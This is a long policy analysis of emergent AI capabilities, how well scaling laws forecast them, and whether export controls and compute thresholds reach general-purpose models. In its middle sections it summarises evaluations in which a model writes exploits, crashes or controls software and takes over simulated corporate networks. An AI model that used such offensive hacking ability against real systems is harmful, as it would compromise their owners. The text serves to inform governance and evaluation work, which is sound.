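The argument is clearly sound for tests of this kind, but the jump can still be dangerous. An attack on a computer network may also need every step to succeed. An intruder who fails at the thirty-first step has not taken over the network, though he may have stolen something on the way. The last column is therefore the relevant one for anyone worried about a takeover, and the jump there is real even though the underlying skill improved smoothly.

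Repeated attempts make the jump somewhat less abrupt. At 3% per attempt, an attacker who can try 20 times has about an even chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent and no failure alerts the defenders.

If the scoring argument is right, someone who had measured the success rate per step in weaker models could have predicted the jump. But the forecast would have to be very accurate. A model that succeeds 95% of the time per step completes the whole task in 19% of attempts, and one that succeeds 97% of the time does so in 38%. An error of two percentage points in the forecast success rate per step would therefore halve or double the forecast for the whole attack, or come close to it.

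Other researchers doubt that scoring explains all the jumps. Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation in 2022 and accepted part of it. On six tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was improving in small models whose test scores were still flat, but they could not tell from this at what size the scores would begin to rise. They also pointed out that some jumps occur in classification tasks, which have no long answers that could earn partial credit.

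Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested the objection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They gave the multiple-choice tests MMLU and C-Eval to copies of models saved at different stages of training. They scored the answers by accuracy, by the probability the model gave to the correct option, and by the Brier score, which measures the squared error of all the probabilities. The two probability measures give partial credit for nearly right answers, yet all three scores began to improve only once the model's loss had fallen below a certain level.

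*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that two models with the same size, data and training compute can differ in whether they acquire an ability. The researchers trained models to add numbers, changing only the random seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its random choices. They then tested the models on longer numbers. The results fell into two clusters, even under a continuous measure of error. A control list based on size, data and training compute could not distinguish the models in one cluster from those in the other. However, the evidence comes from a narrow task and does not show that a dangerous ability in a large model would depend so much on chance.

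Another view is that the models never acquire a separate new ability. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), a review of the dispute, quotes Lu and colleagues, who attribute the apparent new abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and *in-context learning*, which means picking up a task from examples in the request. This explanation may well be right, but it makes little difference to an export official, who has to judge what a buyer could do with the model.

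### Can developers now predict performance on specific tasks?

Researchers have since moved from debating the word "emergent" to testing how often forecasts work. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined results on 46 tasks from an earlier project and found that only 18 (39%) showed performance following a simple curve as the model's loss fell. On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped late, fluctuated widely or showed no trend.

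They also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and found noticeably different trends on three. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, performance improved smoothly in one group's experiments but rose and fell in the other's. The groups had used different model designs and question formats, and one had offered fewer answer choices. A regulator relying on a published trend would need to know a lot about how it was measured.

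The best evidence on the other side comes from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion weights. Earlier forecasters had usually predicted the loss and then converted it into a test score, so that errors from both stages accumulated. The Apple team predicted the score directly from training compute:

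−log Q = A / C^α

Q is the model's accuracy, adjusted so that guessing counts as zero, and C is its training compute. A and α are constants for each benchmark. Suppose α is 0.3, so that ten times as much compute halves the right-hand side, and a small model has an accuracy of 2%. Successive tenfold increases in compute would then raise accuracy to about 14%, 37%, 61% and 78%. The curve is regular, but someone who saw only the models at 2% and 61% might well call the difference a jump.

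The team fitted the formula to smaller runs and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across 12 benchmarks was about two percentage points. The largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This shows that a developer with its own consistent data can often forecast results on a familiar test fairly accurately.

The team fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least five percentage points above chance, because weaker results were too noisy. A developer can therefore use it once an ability has begun to show, but it helps much less with an ability that the smaller models do not show at all. This limitation matters a lot for dangerous abilities, because that is when a warning would be most useful.

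The accuracy of a forecast also depends on how far it extrapolates. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested forecasts by withholding the results of the model trained with the most compute and predicting them from models trained with less. On the benchmark studied, the forecasts were useful if at least one of those models used about a hundredth or more of the target's compute. Below that, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

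Researchers are also trying methods that do not assume a fixed formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network that takes in more information than compute or loss alone, but still describes reliable prediction of specific tasks as a challenge. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes large differences in reasoning and specialist knowledge between models with similar training compute.

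*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, October 2026) showed that some of the trouble with scaling laws comes from careless experiments. Two members of the team had also worked on the 39% finding. Before each training run, researchers choose settings such as how large each adjustment to the weights should be, and small models are very sensitive to these choices. When the team tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size, they could not find a scaling law for loss. With 64 combinations the law was visible, and with 256 it was accurate, even though the smallest models had only 4 million weights.

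This helps in forecasting loss, but the paper is more cautious about specific abilities, saying that better metrics can reduce the irregularities but not eliminate them. It also relies on an earlier finding that models with the same loss have the same capabilities if they were trained on the same data. A developer can predict a new model's loss fairly well, but may not know what the model can do until it tests it.

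These forecasts covered tests of general knowledge, reading, mathematics and short programming tasks, not weapons or cyberattacks. Researchers have years of results on those tests from many models. A new test of a dangerous ability has no such history, so forecasts for it will probably be less accurate.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers, because it was so good at hacking. In the company's account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attributed the model's hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which they said also made it better at repairing software.

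The ability showed most clearly in writing *exploits*, which are programs that use a flaw in other software to do something its owner has not allowed. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, the company's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox web browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. A month before the announcement, the company had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

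A broader test used about a thousand open-source software projects. Anthropic graded the worst crash a model could cause on five tiers, from an ordinary crash to complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached the first tier in at most 175 cases, the second in about 100, and the third only once. Its successor, Mythos Preview, caused 595 crashes in the first two tiers, roughly twice as many, and a handful in the third and fourth. It also took complete control of ten programs, which Opus 4.6 had not done at all.

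Mythos Preview needed little help to find and exploit software flaws. To have it search for unknown flaws, Anthropic gave it a program's source code, an isolated computer to run the program on, and a short instruction that essentially asked it to find a security flaw. It found a 27-year-old flaw that could be used to crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Employees with no formal security training also asked the model to find ways into software overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

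Anthropic sells the model, and outsiders cannot check most of its claims about training. Ars Technica's *Mozilla: Anthropic's Mythos found 271 zero-day vulnerabilities in Firefox 150* (2026) describes a debate over whether the company was exaggerating a fairly normal advance, but the article's main news supported Anthropic. Mozilla said that early access to Mythos Preview had helped it identify 271 vulnerabilities in a single release of Firefox.

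The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, also ran an independent test using "The Last Ones", an imitation company network it had built. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts.

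These results allow a rough check on the scoring argument. If all 32 steps are equally hard and a failed step ends the attempt, an average of 16 steps implies a success rate of about 95.3% per step, and an average of 22 implies about 97.6%. Mythos Preview would then have failed at a given step about half as often as Opus 4.6, which is a solid improvement but hardly a new kind of skill. The same assumptions imply complete success in about 21% of attempts for Opus 4.6 and 46% for Mythos Preview. The actual figures were 0 and 3 out of 10, and with so few attempts, chance could account for the differences. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can retry them, so the exact numbers are unreliable. Still, a change from no takeovers to several does not require a sudden change in the underlying skill.

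The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI gave the models access to the network, nobody was defending it, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. But the results may understate what the models could do, because their performance was still improving when they reached the limit on how much text they could process in an attempt.

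In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second network, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A list entry that identified the model by name could have covered both versions, but a test result from April would already have been out of date in May.

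AISI had also been tracking how long a hacking task the best models could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The first rate would multiply the length by about 2.8 in a year, and the second by almost 6. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. The institute said it could not tell whether this was an isolated break or a new, faster trend. Its test suite also made this hard to judge, because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the two models completed nearly all of them.

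### How unplanned was it?

Broader measures of capability rose more steadily than the takeover results suggest. METR, a research non-profit, measures the length of the software tasks that models can complete. AISI calculated from METR's data that this length had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Including Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time only slightly, to 4 months, so the model performed roughly as a forecaster would have expected on this measure.

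Anthropic's own later tests gave both smooth and abrupt results. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) asked models to steal money from simulations of flawed programs that hold cryptocurrency. Mythos Preview stole $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. The amounts stolen by the company's models since late 2025 fitted a regular exponential trend, but they doubled every 0.7 months, compared with every 1.1 months for earlier models.

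On ExploitBench, by contrast, the jump remained even with partial credit, because one stage was much harder than those before it. Two researchers outside Anthropic built the benchmark, which uses 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs and divides the writing of an exploit into 16 separately checked achievements. All the models could trigger the flaws, and those since Opus 4.6 could make some progress beyond that. Only Mythos Preview could reliably escape the barrier that separates web programs from the rest of the browser. It gained full control with 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model gained full control with any flaw under the same conditions, although one did with two flaws when specialised software directed it.

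The claim that nobody planned the ability also needs qualification. Developers deliberately train their models to write and repair code. Repairing a security flaw requires understanding how it works, which is also much of what an attacker needs to know. Anthropic's phrase, "not explicitly", is compatible with a lot of training on closely related work. People were also already watching this area. Anthropic regularly ran its models on the open-source projects, and AISI had been testing hacking ability since 2023. Developers may not have aimed for the ability, but they had little reason to be surprised by it.

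Neither organisation had established in advance how capable the next model would be. In early 2026 an official could reasonably have expected models to become dangerous hackers, and could have written an entry naming that ability. But setting a size limit that separated Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview would have required test results that did not yet exist. Hacking is also comparatively easy to test for, because a computer can check thousands of times whether a program gives the attacker control. A similar jump in a harmful ability that developers do not regularly test for could go unnoticed until someone used it.

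## Do existing list entries cover a general-purpose AI model?

A company that wants to export a model like Claude Mythos Preview has to classify it under the existing control lists. Kolja Brockmann, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), described in 2026 how exporters could do this for AI algorithms, training data and models. The exporter has to work out whether the model counts as controlled software or controlled technology, and whether an exemption applies. If no entry covers the model, a catch-all control still might.

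The answers depend heavily on the kind of model. They differ, for example, between a targeting model that an arms company has trained to pick out armoured vehicles for a guided missile on the military list and a general-purpose model such as Mythos Preview.

### Is it controlled software?

Some list entries name a type of program and describe it with technical parameters. Others cover any program specially designed or modified for developing, producing or using a controlled item, such as a missile.

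Few entries name AI. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) found that American controls on AI software reached only niche products with unpublished weights. In January 2020, for example, the Commerce Department listed certain software for training neural networks to find objects in satellite and aerial images. Starting in January 2025, the one American entry aimed at general-purpose models, 4E091, covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. The government never enforced the rule behind the entry, and Morrison Foerster confirms that the government removed the entry in November 2026.

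That leaves the "specially designed" test. The targeting model should pass it easily, because the company built it for the missile and it has no other use. The general-purpose model almost certainly fails. The *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool*, an online guide from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gives a similar example under entry 1A007, which covers equipment for setting off explosives electrically. A garage door opener sends a signal that makes another device act, so someone could use it in a bomb. But its range is short and its encoding is less advanced than detonation equipment usually needs, so BIS does not regard it as specially designed for that purpose.

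The parallel is inexact because the garage door opener escapes control partly by not being good enough, whereas a general-purpose model may do a job as well as a program written for it. Mythos Preview can write exploits, but if Anthropic did not train it for that purpose, it is probably outside the Wassenaar entry on hacking tools, which covers software "specially designed or modified" to generate intrusion software. Someone who trained an open-weight model further on a large collection of exploits would find it harder to deny having "modified" it for hacking, even if it ended up less capable than Mythos Preview. Coverage also depends on the country, since SIPRI notes that some governments interpret "specially designed or modified" more strictly than others.

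### Is it "required" technology?

A model might also count as technology. The Wassenaar definition includes "models" among the forms technical data can take, and SIPRI thinks the definition could conceivably cover algorithms, training data and trained AI models.

The American definition of "technology" includes the word "models", but that does little to settle whether it covers AI models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the June 2026 controls on two Anthropic models, traces the word in the definition back to at least 1996, so the drafters presumably had other kinds of model in mind. The Commerce Department treated weights as technology in entry 4E091 (the E stands for technology), but never said whether a whole model was technology too.

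Even if a model counts as technology, the lists control it only if it is "required" for a listed item, meaning peculiarly responsible for the performance the entry describes. SIPRI suggests looking for evidence of this at each stage of a model's development. The basic learning algorithm will rarely meet this test, because developers use the same algorithms for many purposes.

Training data shows more about a model's purpose. To build the targeting model, the arms company might collect thousands of infrared images of armoured vehicles, mark each vehicle's outline and weak points, and add versions in which smoke hides part of the vehicle. These choices all reflect what the missile is supposed to do. According to SIPRI, many arms producers prepare their own data like this or pay someone to make a proprietary data set, which makes export classification easier. Both the data set and the finished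 model could well be required technology for the missile.

SIPRI makes an exception for methods that learn from large sets of unlabelled data, which is how the main training of a general-purpose model works. The text may include rocket engineering papers, but it also includes recipes and court judgments, and nobody chose it for missile development. Developers choose post-training data more deliberately. That data might show that the developer wanted the model to program better, but programming skill is not peculiar to any item on the list. The model may be useful for hundreds of controlled items without being needed for any one of them, so it fails the "required" test. Mayer Brown notes that even the June 2026 letter to Anthropic named no item for which the two models were required.

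The test therefore misses some military uses. SIPRI acknowledges that armed forces may put off-the-shelf models into sensitive systems, but says that controlling every transfer of such widely useful products would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

### Is it in the public domain?

The arms company will keep its targeting model secret, so the public-domain exemption is irrelevant to it. A general-purpose model is generally exempt if its developer publishes the weights for anyone to copy and pass on, though the licence can matter. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that entry 4E091 excluded published weights, but that whether an open-weight model qualified would depend on its licence terms. A model that anyone can use through a website, but whose weights stay secret, does not count as being in the public domain.

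Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, attributes the lenient treatment of open-weight models to the difficulty of containing them after publication. But this leniency lets a developer put a model beyond the reach of most controls by publishing its weights.

### Does a catch-all control apply?

Catch-all controls do not need to describe the model, because they depend on what the recipient will do with it. The two main cases SIPRI lists are uses in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and their delivery systems, and military uses in countries under a United Nations arms embargo. A developer needs a licence to send a copy of its general-purpose model to a foreign institute that it knows is designing nuclear missiles.

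Export controls are much harder to apply to a public service with millions of users. In a letter about cloud computing, BIS (2009) advised that American providers need a licence for any service they know will directly assist chemical or biological weapons work anywhere, or missile work in certain countries. Knowledge includes "an awareness of a high probability", so a provider cannot ignore strong evidence. But BIS also said providers did not have to ask about their customers' nationality.

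Suppose one user in ten million is working on a chemical weapon. A service with 100 million users would then have about ten such people. The developer could be fairly sure they existed without knowing who they were, and it is hard to see which transaction it would ask officials to license. Monitoring conversations for suspicious requests would give it knowledge about some users, though probably not the careful ones.

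Officials also have trouble detecting these transfers. SIPRI says that enforcement depends on special methods such as digital forensic audits, and that some companies and researchers may not realise they are exporters.

### Is remote use an export?

List entries and most catch-all controls apply only when somebody exports something, and BIS has long advised that using software on another company's server is not an export. In a 2009 letter, it reasoned that a company renting out computing power was not sending the customer any goods, software or technology. In 2011, according to Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*, BIS added that letting foreign staff maintain a cloud provider's servers did not count as a deemed export of the customers' files.

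BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the reasoning to finished programs. A foreign user sends data to an American server, which processes it and returns the result. Since the user never downloads the program, "there is no export of software". The opinion concerned encryption products that American companies needed a licence to supply to many foreign governments. BIS concluded that those governments could use the products on a server in the United States without a licence.

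A general-purpose model that stays on its developer's servers fits this description closely. In Reddie's account, foreign users gain access to a capability without possessing the technology. If the advice holds, even an entry that named the model would require a licence only for sending the weights abroad or giving foreign nationals access to them. Foreign customers could keep using the model through a website without a licence.

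The Commerce Department departed from this advice in its June 2026 letter, but Mayer Brown found all three opinions still on the bureau's website. WilmerHale treats the November rule on data centres as an exception to the advice. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks what would be exported if using a model did count as an export: the weights, the computation that produces an answer, or the capability.

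### Controlled information in a model's answers

The 2014 opinion allowed that "there may be export of technology in this context" even when no software moves. This rarely matters for an ordinary program, because someone who uploads a table of figures usually gets the same figures back in another form. But a general-purpose model can give users technical information they did not have before.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that export law already covers AI answers that contain controlled information. The American rules define this information by its content, for example whether someone needs it to design or produce a weapon, so it makes no difference whether an engineer or a model wrote it. An answer about missile guidance could therefore need a licence even if neither the model nor anything in its training data is on a control list.

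The Law Reform Institute, whose researchers wrote the article, tested public models from four leading American developers. It worked with an expert who had classified items for the State Department's arms export office. The researchers asked straightforward questions covering several categories of the US Munitions List and did not try to bypass the models' safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category.

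This shows that the problem is real, but not how large it is. Nobody built anything from the answers to see whether they were correct. The institute also kept the categories secret to avoid helping people evade the rules, so outsiders cannot check the expert's judgement.

Models learn largely from public text, and public information is exempt from the controls. Just Security accepts that this exemption covers many of a model's answers but gives three reasons why it does not cover them all. First, a model may combine scattered facts, or go beyond them, to produce information that has not been published. Second, under the arms export rules, information counts as public only if it is published through certain channels, such as bookshops and libraries, so not everything on the internet qualifies. Third, an answer to one person is not a publication. The third reason adds little by itself, since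 an answer copied from a published handbook is still public information. The first is the strongest, but it would be very awkward to apply, because someone would have to establish that nobody had published the same information before.

According to Just Security, the exporter of a controlled answer is most likely the company that developed the model and gives users access to it. Civil penalties do not depend on fault, so the company could be liable even if a user tricked the model. The 2009 letter may not protect it. In that letter, BIS said that a cloud provider was generally not the exporter of data that customers produced on its machines, but those customers chose which programs to run, and the provider could not see them. An AI developer supplies the program that writes the answer. When the article appeared, neither the State Department nor the Commerce Department had issued authoritative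 guidance.

Complying would be difficult in any case. An expert may need hours to classify one piece of technical information, and the result also depends on who receives it. Information that a Canadian in Canada can receive without a licence may be completely off limits to a Russian in Russia, and users can lie about where they are. Refusing every question related to a controlled subject would make the models much less useful to ordinary engineers and students. Just Security therefore proposes stricter expectations for the most sensitive technologies and looser ones elsewhere, depending partly on whether foreign models can give the same answers.

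The problem is easier to manage inside the company. Foreign employees may use early versions of a model with fewer safeguards, but the company knows who they are and can screen them and log what they do, as universities and defence firms already do for staff who work with controlled technology.

### What would SIPRI's proposals change?

SIPRI wants governments to say more clearly which uses of AI should trigger controls, such as building it into fully autonomous weapons, and to publish guidance on when a model is "specially designed" or "required". Both steps would help the company with the targeting model. For a general-purpose model, the guidance would probably just confirm that it falls outside the lists, unless governments adopted a much broader reading of the two terms.

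Another proposal is to add list entries for sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition, with technical parameters. A general-purpose model that can process images might be able to match faces although nobody built it for that. An entry limited to specially designed systems would exclude that model, while an entry for anything that matches faces accurately enough might cover many general-purpose models, including ones that officials do not want to control.

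The proposal most likely to cover general-purpose models is to extend military end-use controls to more high-risk destinations and users, including buyers who might use AI for serious human rights violations. These controls apply to unlisted items, so regulators would not have to write a list entry describing the model. They would work for sales to a foreign army or police force, but would do little about anonymous users or published weights.

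None of these proposals lets an exporter tell a dangerous general-purpose model from a harmless one before the buyer is known. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could place models of concern in 0Y521, a temporary category for items with no entry yet, but BIS would first have to identify technical parameters that those models share.

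## Does training compute pick out the dangerous models?

Since 2023 the United States, the European Union, California and New York have used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, to decide which AI models need special treatment. It was also the technical parameter in 4E091, the American list entry for model weights. Like a rocket's range, training compute is a single number that the developer chooses in advance and that officials can compare with a threshold. But it is a much rougher guide to what a model can do than range is to what a rocket can do.

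### Counting the operations

A language model reads text in fragments called tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word on average. To process one token, the chips perform roughly one multiplication and one addition for every weight, which makes two operations. During training they also have to work out how to adjust the weights, and this takes about four more. The usual estimate is therefore:

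training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Training compute can also be calculated from chip time. Meta reported using 30.84 million hours of H100 time. At the H100's theoretical speed of 989 trillion operations a second, that would come to 1.1 × 10^26 operations, almost three times the first figure. The result is higher because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and Meta's evidently averaged about 35% of their maximum speed. The American chip rules use theoretical speed. If a rule for models did the same, Llama 3.1 405B would be above a threshold of 10^26 instead of well below it.

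Some models also use only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations for the weights in use and 6 × 10^25 for all of them. The first figure is correct because the chips never perform the other operations. The two figures fall on opposite sides of the EU's threshold, so a rule has to define which operations count as carefully as the bureau eventually defined total processing performance.

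### Where governments set the line

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to test the model and report incidents | Duties began August 2025 |
| US list entry 4E091 | 10^26, unpublished weights only | Export licence | Never enforced, removed November 2026 |
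| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Safety and transparency duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Safety and transparency duties | Takes effect January 2027 |

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first training compute threshold, at 10^26 operations. Companies that trained a model above it had to tell the government about the training, the protection of the weights and the results of safety tests. No publicly known model had used that much compute at the time, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models.

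The EU set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 to train, so the EU's rule covered models that already existed. A developer whose model passes the threshold can try to persuade the European Commission that it poses no systemic risk.

Llama 3.1 405B was trained with nearly four times the compute of the European threshold, but well under the American one. European law therefore presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, while California's law does not cover it. The laws may be consistent, because they impose different duties, but the two thresholds can hardly both mark the point at which models become dangerous.

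Of the five rules, only entry 4E091 restricted exports.

### What entry 4E091 covered

The entry was a small part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mostly with chips. The Biden administration issued the rule in its last week. It took effect on 13 January 2025, and companies had until 15 May to comply. According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*, it would have imposed the first export controls on AI model weights.

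The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) controlled model weights because rivals can often copy a model's design from public documents or work it out themselves, but can produce comparable weights only by running thousands of advanced chips for months. The bureau also worried that people could easily copy weights and remove safeguards, and gave the example of a terrorist group gaining permanent access to everything a model can do.

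The bureau used training compute to decide which weights to control, calling it "a reasonable proxy for the performance of an AI model". It cited research showing that performance rises with compute when the model's design stays the same, and noted that developers fix a compute budget before training. It also acknowledged that better measures might emerge and promised to consider them.

The bureau chose 10^26 partly because of danger and partly because of supply. It said government experts agreed that models at this level would make dangerous activities significantly easier. But it also said that models below the threshold had already "shown concerning capabilities". It did not control those models because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones, so a control would have been ineffective. The threshold therefore marked the level above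 which the United States could still withhold models, which is not quite the level at which models become dangerous.

The entry covered all values learned in training. The count of operations included later fine-tuning but not the collection and preparation of data. Exporters needed a licence for every destination. Officials would presume approval for 18 allies and partners, and denial everywhere else. Companies based in the United States or those 18 countries could also send weights to most of the world without a licence if they met security conditions. A companion rule extended the entry to foreign models trained on chips made with American technology. Staff of American and allied companies could work with the weights without a deemed export licence, whatever their nationality.

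The rule put no new restrictions on using a model over the internet, because the bureau wanted foreign customers to keep the benefits of the best models while the weights stayed in secure places. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, a copy of the legal text, also includes a new "red flag" warning for cloud providers that help certain foreign-owned customers train a model covered by 4E091.

### The exemptions

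When the Bureau of Industry and Security exempted published weights in January 2025, it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the best open-weight models were weaker than the best closed ones. It also concluded that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for now. Small research groups use open-weight models to study safety, and small companies build products such as translation software on them.

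The entry also exempted a published model that someone had trained further, if the additional training took no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the compute needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. The fixed amount was generous, at more than half of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B from scratch. The percentage would have applied only once matching the best published model took more than 8 × 10^25 operations.

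The entry also excluded any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to train one as capable as the best published model, judged by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". The bureau saw no point in controlling a closed model that was weaker than one anybody could download, because nobody would bother to steal it. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that this exclusion could exempt closed models even above 10^26 operations. For example, if matching the best published model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would not have needed a licence. Exporters could classify their own models or ask the bureau to do so, and two government bodies, the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, could issue technical opinions.

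This exclusion had a flaw, because the number of operations needed to match a given model falls as training methods improve. On 20 January 2025, five days after the rule's publication, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model roughly level with OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests. R1 was based on V3, so it had probably taken fewer than 4 × 10^24 operations. Under a literal reading, the floor would then have stayed far below 10^26. An American company that had used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a worse model than R1 would still have needed a licence to export it. The bureau stated plainly in its explanation that weaker closed models should be exempt, so officials would probably have read the entry generously, though they never had to decide.

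### How the entry ended

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told enforcement staff not to apply it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) lists the administration's reasons: unnecessary burdens on industry, tension with countries placed in a second tier, and a claim that the rule would have "stifled American innovation". ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* describes strong opposition from those countries and from the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. Their complaints were about limits on chips, and none of the administration's stated reasons concerned whether compute is a good measure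 of an AI model.

The entry stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, which, according to the law firm Pillsbury, left companies to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the government's auditors whether the press release announcing the change legally counted as a rule. The bureau sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, but Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the bureau withdrew it about two weeks later. That draft was also mainly about chips. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, citing Reuters, describes fast approval for up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and negotiations between governments for clusters of 200,000 or more. So 4E091 was still in the regulations in June 2026, when the government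 controlled two Anthropic models by letter instead.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight confirms that both the control list entry and its companion rule for foreign models are gone. Morrison Foerster points out that the bureau kept part of the Diffusion Rule, the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made chips. The bureau's summary describes the change as formalising the decision of May 2025, and its press release did not mention model weights. The removal is poor evidence against compute thresholds, because nobody ever tried this one.

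### Why use compute at all?

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by the policy researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, is probably the fullest defence of compute thresholds. They argue that compute is the best available measure for deciding which general-purpose models deserve a closer look. A developer has to plan its training compute months ahead to secure enough chips, so officials can learn about a model before there is anything to test. Outsiders can also partly check the figure, since a large training run leaves cloud bills, electricity records and logs.

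Compute is also expensive. An H100 running at 40% of its maximum speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, or about $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. A threshold at this level spares universities and almost all start-ups, so officials deal with only a few rich companies.

Larger training runs also tend to produce new abilities, including dangerous ones, before smaller runs do. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that better training methods let small developers match what only the leaders could do before, but also let the leaders go further. If so, a threshold near the frontier can give officials some warning of a dangerous ability, even though it cannot stop the ability from spreading.

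I think this case is good within its limits, but Heim and Koessler do not use it to argue for an export ban.

They want officials to use compute to choose which models to examine, and evaluations to decide what happens next. Entry 4E091 had no evaluation stage. For most of the world, license applications to export a model above the compute threshold faced a presumption of denial, regardless of the model's capabilities.

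Training compute is also harder to verify than the parameters on older lists. An inspector can measure a steel plate's strength by pulling a sample until it breaks, but nobody can work out a model's training compute from the weights alone. The file shows how many weights there are, but not how many tokens the developer trained the model on. Officials who doubt an exporter's figure have to examine the company's records.

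### The same ability for less compute

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, set out the main objections in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold. Part of her evidence was that small models regularly outperform much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, beat Falcon 180B, a model from the previous year with more than 20 times as many weights.

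That comparison slightly overstates the problem, because a threshold is set in operations, not weights. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the formula, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 operations and Falcon about 4 × 10^24, so the newer model still needed only about a fifth of the compute.

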